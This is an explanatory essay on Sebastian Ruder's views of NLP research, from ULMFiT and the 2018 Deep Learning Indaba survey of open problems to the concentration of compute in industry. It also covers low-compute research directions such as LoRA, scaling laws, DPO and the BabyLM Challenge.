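# Sebastian Ruder on NLP research in the era of large language models

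## Ruder's work and the 2018 survey of open problems

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, such as spam filters, translation programs and chatbots. Sebastian Ruder is an NLP researcher based in Berlin. He is known for ULMFiT (2018), an early method of reusing language models that he published with Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, and for essays on which of the field's problems were worth working on. He studied computational linguistics in Heidelberg and Dublin, then did his doctorate at the Insight Research Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland while working for AYLIEN, a Dublin text-analytics startup. His 2019 thesis, discussed in an episode of the podcast The Thesis Review, was on transfer learning, which uses what a model has learned on one task to help with another. He went on to DeepMind and then to Google in Berlin,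 where, according to his *About* page, he worked on under-represented languages. In *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* (2024) he announced a move to Cohere, a startup that builds language models for businesses. By February 2025, when he gave the talk *Multilingual LLM Evaluation in Practical Settings* (2025), he was at Meta, and the Workshop on Multilingual and Multicultural Evaluation (2026) still listed him there in March 2026.

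Ruder published most of his opinions on his blog and in a newsletter, *NLP News*. The early essays, from 2018 and 2019, cover pre-trained models and a conference session on open problems. According to the newsletter's archive, *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, on what researchers can do without much computing power, appeared on 19 December 2023. Three more essays appeared in early 2024: *The Big Picture of AI Research* (18 January), the job-market essay (12 February) and *True Zero-shot MT*, on teaching a model a new language (27 February). *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* followed on 13 May 2024. The newsletter's feed had nothing newer in June 2026, and the same essay is at the top of his blog's home page. The essays therefore record what he thought between 2018 and 2024, and he has since changed employer and may well have changed his mind.

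### From one system per task to one pre-trained model

Until about 2018, a team that wanted both a spam filter and a question-answering program trained two separate systems. Each was a neural network, made of layers containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusted those numbers until the network's outputs matched examples that people had labelled by hand, and each new task needed its own labelled examples. Teams did share word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one for each word, computed once from unlabelled text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Embeddings filled only the first layer of the network, and the other layers started from random values. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), Ruder put the usual gain from embeddings on tasks with little data at two or three percentage points, and compared using them to starting an image-recognition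 system with only edge detectors.

The alternative was to train the whole network beforehand on one general task. This first stage, called pre-training, takes the most computation. The task that became standard was language modelling, which means predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It requires no labelling because any text already contains the answers. The task is also harder than it looks. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", Ruder pointed out, a model has to recognise that "but" introduces a contrast and that a word like "delicious" fits. A second stage, fine-tuning, then trains the network further on a smaller and more specific dataset, which takes less computation. The essay's title refers to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, because computer-vision researchers had worked this way for years with networks trained on it.

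ULMFiT was one of the first methods to make pre-training and fine-tuning work for text. Other researchers had fine-tuned a language model in 2015, but they needed millions of documents from the target domain. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but the field had lacked the right training technique. Without it, models overfitted small datasets, and fine-tuning erased what they had learned in pre-training (catastrophic forgetting). Their method has three stages.

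1. Pre-train a three-layer recurrent network, which works through a text word by word and carries a running state forward, on 28,595 Wikipedia articles (103 million words).
2. Continue the next-word training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, ignoring the labels.
3. Add two new layers that output a category, and train with the labels.

Most of the novelty was in how gradually stages two and three changed the model. Lower layers hold more general information, so they should change less. Howard and Ruder therefore set each layer's learning rate (the step size) to that of the layer above divided by 2.6. They also raised the learning rates quickly over the first tenth of training, then lowered them slowly. In stage three, they trained only the top layer at first, then added the others one at a time from the top down.

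They tested the method on six text-classification datasets. According to the abstract, it cut error by 18–24% on "the majority" of them, which is slightly generous. The paper's own results show cuts of that size over the best earlier systems on three of the six (on the IMDb film reviews, from 5.9% to 4.6%) and of 2–8% on the others. The result on small data mattered more. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many, which is the figure in the abstract. Much of the reduction in labelled data thus came from having plenty of unlabelled text of the right kind, which many of the world's languages lack. Howard did most of the work on the algorithm and Ruder most of the experiments and writing.

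In the ImageNet essay, Ruder predicted that within a year practitioners would download pre-trained language models instead of word embeddings. They did, and the models kept growing. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token. It can do many tasks from a plain-language instruction, without fine-tuning. Ruder's later essays use several terms that came with this growth. *Compute* is the processor time needed to train or run a model, often counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, though its developer may keep the training data secret. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare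 models. *Saturation* occurs when models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, and *contamination* occurs when a benchmark's test items appear in a model's training data.

In 2018 Ruder was enthusiastic about pre-training but did not think it was sufficient. He wrote that language modelling was only a proxy for understanding and that most common-sense knowledge is hard to learn from text alone. He made a similar point in *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*, writing that real understanding would probably take new methods and models. Most of the experts he surveyed that year tended to agree.

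### The Indaba survey

The 2018 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, brought more than 500 students and researchers to Stellenbosch, South Africa. Ruder organised its NLP session with Herman Kamper, a lecturer at Stellenbosch University, and Stephan Gouws. In the weeks beforehand, they asked NLP experts four questions. What are the three biggest open problems? What was the most influential work of the past decade? What, if anything, has led the field in the wrong direction? What advice would you give a postgraduate starting now? The experts answered in their own words and at any length.

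Deep Learning Indaba's *Frontiers in Natural Language Processing Expert Responses* (2018) contains answers from 26 people, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers working in South Africa. Ruder (2018), in *Deep Learning Indaba 2018 edition*, spoke of more than 30 experts, so either he rounded up or some answers were not published. The session took place on 13 September, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme* (2018). Ruder lectured on the field's recent history, and Kamper then chaired a panel of Ruder, Gouws, Jade Abbott, Bernardt Duvenhage and Omoju Miller.

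In his 2019 account of the session, *The 4 Biggest Open Problems in NLP*, Ruder listed the four problems he said the experts had mentioned most often.

Nobody in the survey thought that existing models understood natural language. Isabelle Augenstein gave the example of a sentence in which someone gets into a car. The person must first have opened the door, but writers leave this out because every reader knows it, so it seldom appears in the text used to train models.

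**Low-resource settings.** A low-resource language has little digital text or annotated data to train on. Several experts widened the problem to include any dialect, subject area or task with few examples.

**Reasoning about large or multiple documents.** The recurrent networks of the time handled long passages badly. The goal was to handle tasks like NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about whole books and film scripts. Ruder left open whether the field needed better models or just more data, though he leaned towards better models.

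**Datasets, problems and evaluation.** Lea Frermann described systems trained to answer questions about pictures. Most "how many" questions in the data had the answer two, so the systems learned to answer "two" and failed on a picture with three horses.

Ruder published no counts, but the answers are public, so anyone can tally them. The table uses only answers to the first question. It shows how many people raised each theme, and one person can appear under several themes. The lower figure includes only people who named the theme explicitly, and the higher figure adds those who came close to it.

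| Theme | People (of 26) | What the higher figure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages or scarce training data | 13–14 | a wish for methods that cover more languages and domains |
| Language understanding | 7–13 | common sense, reasoning, implied meaning, semantics |
| Dialogue systems | 5–8 | text generation or evaluation, with dialogue as an example |
| Long or multiple documents | 4–6 | summarisation and discourse |
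| Datasets and evaluation | 4–5 | estimating worst-case performance |
| Compute | 0 | |

Scarce data ranks first on either reading, and ten of the fourteen people counted under it specifically mentioned languages. Understanding ranks second, with a wide range, because its count depends heavily on whether complaints about common sense are included.

The lower entries on Ruder's list depend partly on how he grouped the answers. At least as many people named dialogue as named long documents, and probably more. Ruder knew that dialogue had come up several times and put it under understanding. That is defensible, since Kevin Gimpel argued in his answer that even the difficulties of generating text come down to machines not understanding it. But Ruder also wrote that reasoning over long contexts is closely related to understanding, so by the same logic he could have put long documents there and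 listed dialogue separately. Evaluation looks weak in the table but deserves its place, because at least four further people (Augenstein, Frermann, Jan Buys and Sebastian Riedel) blamed flawed benchmarks or the chase for high scores on them when asked what had led the field astray.

None of the 26 respondents listed compute, whether the cost of training or access to processors, as an open problem. Five years later, in his December 2023 essay, Ruder described it as the main constraint on NLP research. Respondents may have left it out because the phrase "open problems in NLP" suggests scientific questions rather than budgets. But they could have raised it in answer to the third and fourth questions, and none did.

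The survey is good evidence of what well-informed people were worried about in 2018, but it cannot support a ranking of the field's opinion. The organisers chose whom to ask, and nobody knows how many declined. Low-resource languages were bound to come up at an African conference; Maletšabisa Molapo marked her answer on datasets for African languages "[In Africa]". With 26 people, a gap of one or two between themes is too small to be meaningful. The survey also did not ask for predictions, though Kyunghyun Cho came close to offering one. He declined to name a problem and wrote that the bigger question was when the next leap would come, after statistical methods in the 1990s and deep learning around 2012–2015. He guessed that somebody new would start it. Kevin Knight answered all four questions with one reply, that people should do whatever they want, and asked readers to take it seriously.

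### What the panel disagreed about

The panel first disagreed about how much linguistic knowledge researchers should build into a model by hand. David Silver of DeepMind, who lectured at the same conference, argued that a system should ultimately learn everything for itself, including the learning algorithm. Ruder reported that many of the surveyed experts wanted to build in some structure. Miller, then a data scientist at GitHub, doubted that anyone could build in understanding without knowing how it works in people or how to measure it. She suggested having machines write programs from high-level specifications. She also suggested reviving hand-made resources from earlier decades, such as FrameNet (a catalogue of typical situations and the roles in them), for use with statistical methods.

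The written answers divide more evenly than Ruder's summary suggests. Annie Louis and Buys asked for more prior knowledge in models. But Felix Hill thought that untested intuitions about how to represent language had harmed the field, Brink van der Merwe blamed Chomsky's linguistics, and Mikel Artetxe objected to people who dismiss any approach that ignores linguistics. Ruder himself disagreed with Silver, who wanted to judge a learning system by how it performs as its experience grows without limit. Ruder replied in his newsletter that performance after a handful of examples matters more in most cases, because real-world examples are limited. Who is right depends on whether data and compute will keep getting cheaper faster than researchers can find good structure to build in, which neither man could have known in 2018.

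The discussion then turned to whether a machine can learn language from text at all. Gouws observed that humans learn it through experience, with a body in an environment. Taken to its conclusion, this suggests that a single learning algorithm, given a rich enough world and suitable rewards, could acquire understanding from the ground up. But AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had needed a huge computing infrastructure to master one board game with fixed rules, and a simulated world would need far more. Compute came up only a few times in the discussion, here as a reason against an approach. Ruder advised against waiting for a fully embodied agent and favoured smaller steps, such as simulated environments or combining text with images.

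Bengio's written answer went further. He argued that training on vast quantities of text could not produce intelligent understanding under any neural architecture unless researchers also solved the problem of building models of how the world works. He called the hope that it could "greed", meaning an appetite for quick results. This is the firmest prediction in the document, and the later progress of text-trained models has made it harder to defend, although one can always reply that such models have learned a world model in training. Miller raised emotion as a further obstacle to embodied agents. Gouws answered that a system can recognise feelings in others without having them, and gave the example of sociopaths, who can pass for people who feel.

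The panel debated whether each low-resource language needs its own tools. Duvenhage thought languages have enough in common for one universal language model to serve them all, if someone could find the data and compute to train it. Gouws thought the answer depended on the task. Researchers can align the word embeddings of two languages using a list of translated word pairs, or even without one, and the result is good enough to sort articles by topic but too coarse for translation. Question answering needs thousands of training examples, which most languages do not have. He added that too few people were working on the problem, given that Africa alone has between 1,250 and 2,100 languages.

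Someone in the audience then asked whether the benefits would also be small, since these languages have so little text. Gouws disagreed vehemently. He said engineers tend to think in terms of fitting data or raising a benchmark score, and by that measure a language with little text offers little to gain. But the purpose of the work is to remove barriers, so that people can read news written in a language they do not know, or ask about their health when they have no doctor. The benefit depends on what speakers cannot do now, regardless of how much text their language has.

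This is a convincing reply about value, but a system trained on very little text may still work badly. Abbott gave a partial answer, that where speakers have nothing, even a crude program that counts words and ignores their order can make a large difference. Etienne Barnard, who was in the audience, raised a harder objection. In his work on speech systems, he had noticed that users often preferred an English system that coped with their dialect to one in their own language. That is one researcher's impression, but it bears directly on demand, and the panel had no data to counter it.

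They also differed on why so few people did this work. An audience member blamed incentives, since a good score on English-to-German translation gets noticed and work on a small language does not. Gouws thought the unsolved problems were incentive enough, but that the people best placed to work on them lacked the skills and needed to be taught. Abbott thought the main problem was the lack of datasets, and that creating them and hosting them openly would give others a reason to start and make the work easier. Ruder noted that test data alone would often be enough, because it lets researchers measure how well a model trained on other languages performs on a new one.

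## Who has the compute, and what is left for universities

At the 2018 panel, Gouws had blamed a shortage of skills and Abbott a shortage of datasets. In his December 2023 essay, *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, Ruder wrote that researchers had often lacked promising areas and hypotheses to explore, but that compute was now a constraint much harder to overcome. LLMs held the best scores on most benchmarks, but fine-tuning them was expensive, and hardly anyone outside a few industry labs could afford to pre-train one.

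Two months later, in the essay on his job move, Ruder described how research inside companies had changed. Findings used to take months or years to reach a product, if they ever did. Then pre-trained models became good enough to use directly. When Google added BERT, its 2018 language model, to its search engine, it made one of the biggest quality gains in the engine's history. Answers to questions such as how to measure the quality of generated text now had commercial value, so companies grew reluctant to publish them. Researchers with unproven ideas had to justify them alongside colleagues whose work would soon be in a product.

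The papers on GPT-3 (OpenAI) and PaLM (Google) still described the models' design and data, although outsiders could use them only through an API, an online interface that returns a model's output. The papers on GPT-4, PaLM-2 and Gemini disclosed neither design nor data. Projects had also grown, with Ruder counting more than 300 authors for BLOOM, more than 200 for GPT-4 and more than 900 for Gemini. He thought such large teams made decisions more slowly. These projects also drew in people who might otherwise have looked for alternatives to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs.

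Ruder, an industry researcher based in Europe, wrote this to explain why he had joined Cohere, and he labelled it personal opinion. He had first-hand knowledge of publishing but a less direct view of universities. He had a personal interest in the contrast between open and closed companies, since he gave Cohere's openness as a reason for joining. He also had an interest in his claim that a startup had become a serious alternative to a PhD. He qualified that claim by saying that startups teach current methods faster, but a PhD is better for people who want to follow their own curiosity and learn to design experiments.

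The author counts mix two kinds of project. BLOOM was a public collaboration in which many institutions pooled their resources, whereas Gemini came from one company. Ordinary projects also remain small. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who publish on large pre-trained models for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* and found that the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days.

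The neglect of alternatives began before the LLM projects and their giant teams, which probably made it worse. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and several complained that everyone had converged on one approach. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. Interviewees blamed shared software, which makes the popular method the easiest to use, and reviewers who punish anything unusual.

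### The argument from precedent

Ruder was still optimistic. He argued that breakthroughs often come from using massive compute inefficiently, and that better machines and ideas later bring the cost down. His oldest example comes from machine translation, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed at a workshop that his translation system kept improving as he gave it more text, up to more than a trillion words on over a thousand processor cores. One of the paper's co-authors was there and remembers the alarm. Commercial systems then dominated the rankings for translation into English for several years. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, largely thanks to KenLM, a program that stored and searched the language models of that era very efficiently.

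The gap closed partly because Google's lead had stopped growing. Each further gain of the same size required twice as much text, so well-funded teams looked for quicker gains elsewhere while ordinary computers kept improving. Saphra and colleagues point out that nobody in 2005 could have foreseen this outcome and that it took the efforts of many researchers. They also note that the compute used for LLMs was growing much faster than hardware was improving.

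Ruder's other precedents are different. GloVe was a university alternative to Google's word2vec, but there was little gap to close because an ordinary server can compute the word embeddings that both produce. ELMo and his own ULMFiT came from non-profits and universities in 2018, before BERT, and companies then scaled up the idea. This supports his claim that academic work shapes the next era, but it is no evidence that academics catch up.

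Ruder took two examples of computing needs from a 2018 article by Stephen Merity. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported on a network that had learned to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, three servers with a total of 24 ordinary cores and 12 graphics processors were enough. Much of the apparent reduction came from switching to graphics processors, each of which contains over a thousand simpler cores, so the ratio of 16,000 to 24 is a poor measure of the reduction.

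The second example is neural architecture search, in which a program designs a neural network by trying out many candidates. An early version used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. Just over a year later, a search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU. That is a reduction of about 2,000 to 2,700 times, while Ruder's essay gives 1,000. The GPUs were probably not identical, but no plausible difference between them would account for a reduction that large.

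Compute requirements like the earlier one had shut universities out. According to a post introducing *NAS-Bench-101*, a benchmark for this kind of search, nobody in academia could meaningfully take part when single experiments needed 800 GPUs for weeks. When the more efficient method appeared, Clark (2018) credited researchers at Google as well as Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, so universities had industry help in reducing the compute needed.

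Ruder himself raised the objections that companies can also scale up methods that need less compute, so greater scale may still produce the best results, and that closed models are hard to build on. He replied that strong open models kept appearing and that companies wanted smaller models because they are cheaper to run. He also expected scaling to run into limits, because developers were running out of online text and chips were approaching the physical limits of miniaturisation. The limits on chips could also hurt researchers with little compute, since KenLM's users had relied on computers getting cheaper.

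### The gap in 2025 and 2026

What happened in translation can happen again only if the leaders slow down, and so far they have not. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, using criteria such as record results and citations. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a figure for the world's total AI computing capacity.

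The best source on the compute used in ordinary NLP research is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The median paper's hardware had a peak speed of 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, the speed of four Nvidia A100 chips.

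| Quantity | Reported change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | doubles about every 5 months | 5.3 times |
| World AI computing capacity since 2022 (Stanford HAI) | | 3.3 times |
| GPU speed in the median NLP paper, 2020–2025 (Chen and colleagues) | 91 to 1,248 | 1.7 times |
| Moore's law, as Saphra and colleagues state it | doubles every 2 years | 1.4 times |

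The rows are not strictly comparable, because training compute is speed multiplied by time, and a lab can make up for slower machines by running them longer. Even so, the differences are large. In the eight years between Och's talk and the academic win, computing power grew 16-fold, following Moore's law. At the current rate, the compute used to train notable models grows that much in 20 months. Training compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever, so its growth must eventually slow, but by then the leaders will be much further ahead than Google was in 2005.

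*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, which found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) mention an OpenAI program that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft after nine days of training on 720 GPUs. The same training would take almost four and a half years on four of those GPUs. Togelius and Yannakakis add that published runs leave out months or years of failed attempts, so a lab needs constant access to hardware on OpenAI's scale.

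Access to compute also varies widely among universities. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that three universities and the national science agency hold about 74% of Australia's institutional GPU capacity. In the United States, shared national computers are meant to even out access, but researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on them between 2014 and 2023.

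Industry produces most of the notable models, just as it has most of the hardware. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 (91.6%) to industry, five to industry and academia together, and one to academia alone. The list confirms Ruder's account of who builds the leading systems, but it is a poor measure of who has the ideas, because it favours record results and therefore those who can pay for them.

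His account of secrecy has held up too. Developers didn't release the training code for 80 of those 95 models, and they made it open source for only four. In 2020, the two groups of models were about the same size. The most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an API (45 of 95).

The second most common way to release a model was to publish its weights for unrestricted use, so Ruder was right that developers would keep releasing open models. The best open models now come from China and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of training data. Its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes far more than the weights. This result is good evidence for Ruder's thesis that capability becomes cheaper,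 though matching on several benchmarks doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, and Ai2 has more resources than most university labs.

The cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly, often within a year or two. BERT once seemed out of reach for many small labs and now runs on a laptop. But these precedents don't show that universities will catch up, because the cost of matching the best current system keeps rising. Reviewers also increasingly expect authors to match it. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees recalled that everybody used to know Google's system was better, and nobody had to match its accuracy to publish.

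Running models has also become a large expense. AI agents call a model repeatedly as they write code and carry out experiments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Togelius and Yannakakis had imagined an academic scraping together $50,000 for cloud computing, which would last 21 days at that rate. OpenAI does not pay itself list prices, and its staff may use far more than they need. But an academic who wants to work the same way has to pay, and downloading a free model does not help much without GPUs to run it on.

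Within academic NLP, compute matters less for doing influential work than one might expect. Among the papers whose GPUs Chen and colleagues could quantify, the top fifth by hardware had 84–90% of the total GPU capability in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. After adjusting for topic, venue and team size, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. Even in 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more GPUs.

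Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, but a stronger one between computing speed and citations. Chen and colleagues' study also omits companies' technical reports and has no data on the hardware behind an API. So it shows that a researcher can become well known among NLP academics with a handful of GPUs. It doesn't show whether those academics still influence the leading models, because citations at their own conferences don't measure that.

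### What academics should do instead

Ruder advised developing methods on small models, publishing the code and letting others scale the methods up. He borrowed an analogy from Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who gave a keynote on academic NLP in December 2023 titled "Nothing but blue skies!", that nobody expects aerospace students to build a new aeroplane. The analogy is fair about cost, but aerospace students can learn the physics of flight from a textbook, whereas nobody can know what went into a closed model except the company that built it. R. Thomas McCoy of Yale, one of 19 researchers Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed about the effect of LLMs on the field, said that anyone testing an AI system's abilities should choose one whose training data they can inspect.

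The advice also depends on results from small models carrying over to large ones. Togelius and Yannakakis, who both work on AI for games, recommend toy problems but warn that language problems are hard to scale down beyond a certain point. The record in translation is mixed. Saphra and colleagues write that gains in efficiency usually hold at any size. Gains from adding grammar or meaning did not. Academics showed that these methods helped when data was scarce, but Google tested them at full scale, and its system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired. Ruder's plan is therefore safer for someone making training more efficient than for someone adding linguistic knowledge.

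Neural networks, a different method altogether, finally displaced that system. A few researchers had been trying them for translation since at least 2006, with little notice from the rest of the field. Once GPUs were powerful enough, neural systems took over the annual competitions within about two years, and Google switched in 2016. This fits Togelius and Yannakakis's suggestion that academics try things that "shouldn't work", because a university loses less from a failed experiment than a company does. But this example covers only the researchers who succeeded. Others spent those years on grammar-based translation, and it was clear only in hindsight which group had chosen the better method.

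Ehud Reiter would move further from LLMs than Ruder. In *What Should Academic NLP Researchers Focus on?* (2023), he expected companies to produce the most important LLM papers for another five years and wanted academics to explore what companies ignore. One of his students was working on an app to help Nigerians drive more safely. Nigeria's road death rate is almost ten times Britain's, but there is little money to be made there. Reiter sees academics as useful because they do work companies never would, whereas Ruder's plan has companies adopting what academics invent.

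Reiter also wanted universities to test commercial systems, since nobody would trust OpenAI or Google to judge ChatGPT impartially. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta Magazine that she dropped plans for a new benchmark after GPT-3 appeared, because measuring a company's model amounted to "product testing for free". Reiter wants testing to give the public reliable information about products, as it has about medicines, whereas Rogers wants to learn something about machine learning that remains useful after the product is gone.

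Iz Beltagy of Ai2 disagreed more directly with Ruder's view that research could have an impact without building complete, expensive systems. He compared LLMs to the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that somebody has to build the huge machine to keep advancing the field. After ChatGPT, Ai2 set out to build an LLM. Governments paid for the collider, however, and physicists share it. Togelius and Yannakakis hoped that universities would build open models together, but they said a single lab cannot do this because PhD students need first-author papers within a few years, and a large project keeps many people on one paper.

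In interviews with Quanta, McCoy said ChatGPT had wiped out entire types of research, whereas a rival's paper normally ends only one project. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had tried GPT-3 on his former students' thesis topics and thought he could redo five years of work in a month. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said probing a model takes less expertise than before, but only people with plenty of computing power can do it properly. Rogers was unworried because she did not think anyone had solved language.

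Kyunghyun Cho's writing shows that finding research questions and finding jobs are separate problems. He co-wrote the hopeful paper with Saphra, but a year later his *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24* (Cho, 2024) described PhD students, including some of his own, who felt betrayed. He wrote that companies had once hired people with doctorates to prepare for a revolution and let them choose their topics. Now that LLMs were products, the work was standardised, and graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree could do it. Researchers were also losing freedom because managers could see which work brought in money.

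Cho's account supports Ruder's view that a doctorate is no longer the only way into the field, but it is bad news for anyone who started one for the career. Cho noted that his own employer in antibody design was still hiring PhDs in other areas of machine learning, but he could not think of a way to help the students he had met at the conference, and he apologised. Startups do not replace the lost research posts either. Togelius and Yannakakis, who co-founded one, say that most startups do development rather than research, and that a few million in early funding does not buy experiments on OpenAI's scale.

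## Low-compute research directions and the experiments behind them

Ruder's December 2023 essay named five areas where he thought researchers could do important work without much compute: efficient methods, small-scale problems, data-constrained settings, evaluation and reasoning. He drew on several earlier lists, including two from university groups. In May 2023, Ignat and colleagues, PhD students in one lab, listed areas from child language acquisition to healthcare and deliberately left out work on developing LLMs. That October, Li and colleagues proposed more than twenty dissertation-sized topics in *Defining a New NLP Playground*, including theory and work with other disciplines.

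Ruder's list is shorter and stays closer to the LLMs themselves. This focus makes it riskier, because a cheaper way to train LLMs has to work on full-size models, while a study of how children learn words can succeed whatever happens in industry.

### Efficient methods

Most work on efficiency had gone into attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others. Ruder wanted people to look for efficiency gains everywhere else too, from filtering the training data to collecting human annotations. One general trick he recommended was low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two much smaller ones.

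The best-known example is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021. Most of an LLM's parameters are in matrices, and a typical one might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, whereas LoRA freezes them and learns a correction to add to the matrix. The correction is the same size as the original matrix, but it is the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together contain only 65,536 parameters, 0.4% as many. The 8 is the rank, and it limits the correction to eight independent patterns of change. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task seldom needs many more. After training, the user can add the correction to the original matrix, so the adapted model takes no more compute to run than the original.

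Training 0.4% of the parameters still takes far more than 0.4% of the memory, because the frozen parameters have to stay on the GPU. The saving comes from not storing the extra data that training needs for each parameter it adjusts. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues trained 10,000 times fewer parameters but cut memory use only to about a third. In 2023, QLoRA, from the University of Washington, shrank the frozen parameters by storing them at four bits each, which was enough to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one large GPU. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, found that LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning at teaching models programming and mathematics, though the models kept more of what they already knew.

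LoRA made fine-tuning affordable for universities but did not make pre-training cheaper. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) attribute over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese model, to pre-training.

How would anyone know that a new pre-training method was worth using on a model that size? In *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, Ruder proposed the scaling law as the test. The clearest sign of success, he wrote, is that a method "reduces the coefficient (in other words, lowers the slope)". Those are two different things. A simple scaling law for model size is

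L = E + A/N^α

where L is the model's error at predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and E is the error that would remain at any size. A is the coefficient and α the exponent. If you plot L − E against N with both axes logarithmic, the law becomes a straight line. A sets its height and α its slope. (On ordinary axes a smaller A does make the curve flatter, which may be what Ruder had in mind.)

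The difference matters a lot to someone working on small models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 in 2022. With that value, a method that cuts A by 10% is equivalent to having 36% more parameters at every model size, because (1/0.9)^(1/0.34) is 1.36. The benefit of a method that changes α depends on model size. The table shows three hypothetical methods that give the same benefit at 100 million parameters. Each figure is how many more parameters a model trained the old way would need to match the method's performance.

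| Change to the scaling law | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falls by 10%, α stays at 0.34 | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| α rises to 0.35 | 36% | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| α falls to 0.33 | 36% | 27% | 19% | 11% |

In the last two rows, A also changes so that all three methods give the same result at 100 million parameters. A researcher who tests only at that size can't tell them apart. Testing at several small sizes might reveal the difference, but the researcher would have to measure α to within 0.01, and ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide a difference that small.

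### Small-scale problems

Ruder still advised starting with small models. He gave the example of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that started with small models and then spread. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford had published it earlier in 2023.

DPO replaced part of the procedure that companies used to turn a raw language model into a helpful chatbot. In that procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then practises producing answers that the second model scores highly. The last step uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which is expensive and temperamental. Rafailov and colleagues showed algebraically that the second model is unnecessary, because the language model's own probabilities can do the scoring. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

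−log σ(β[log(p_w/r_w) − log(p_l/r_l)])

p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and r_w and r_l are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The method needs only a file of comparisons and works like ordinary fine-tuning.

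One of the DPO paper's experiments used GPT-2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, on the same IMDb film reviews that Howard and Ruder used for ULMFiT. The code was public and worked with the usual software, and by December Ruder reported that people were applying the method to newer models such as Llama-2. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, including the version with 405 billion parameters, and Ai2 used it in late 2025 for Olmo 3, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers now train reasoning mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rather than DPO, and the closed labs don't publish their recipes.

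DPO is a favourable example, though, because it has two advantages that a new pre-training method lacks. Its algebra holds for a model of any size, and trying it on a big open model took only a fine-tuning run.

Ruder also recommended benchmarks designed for small budgets, of which the BabyLM Challenge has the longest record. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small), roughly the amount of language a person encounters while growing up. ULMFiT's 103 million words of Wikipedia would have slightly exceeded the Strict limit. The organisers want to learn about human language acquisition and efficient training, and to let groups without much hardware compete. In 2024, entrants did better by training on the same text many more times, which favoured those with more GPUs. Since 2025, training in the Strict track has therefore been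 limited to a billion words in total, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text.

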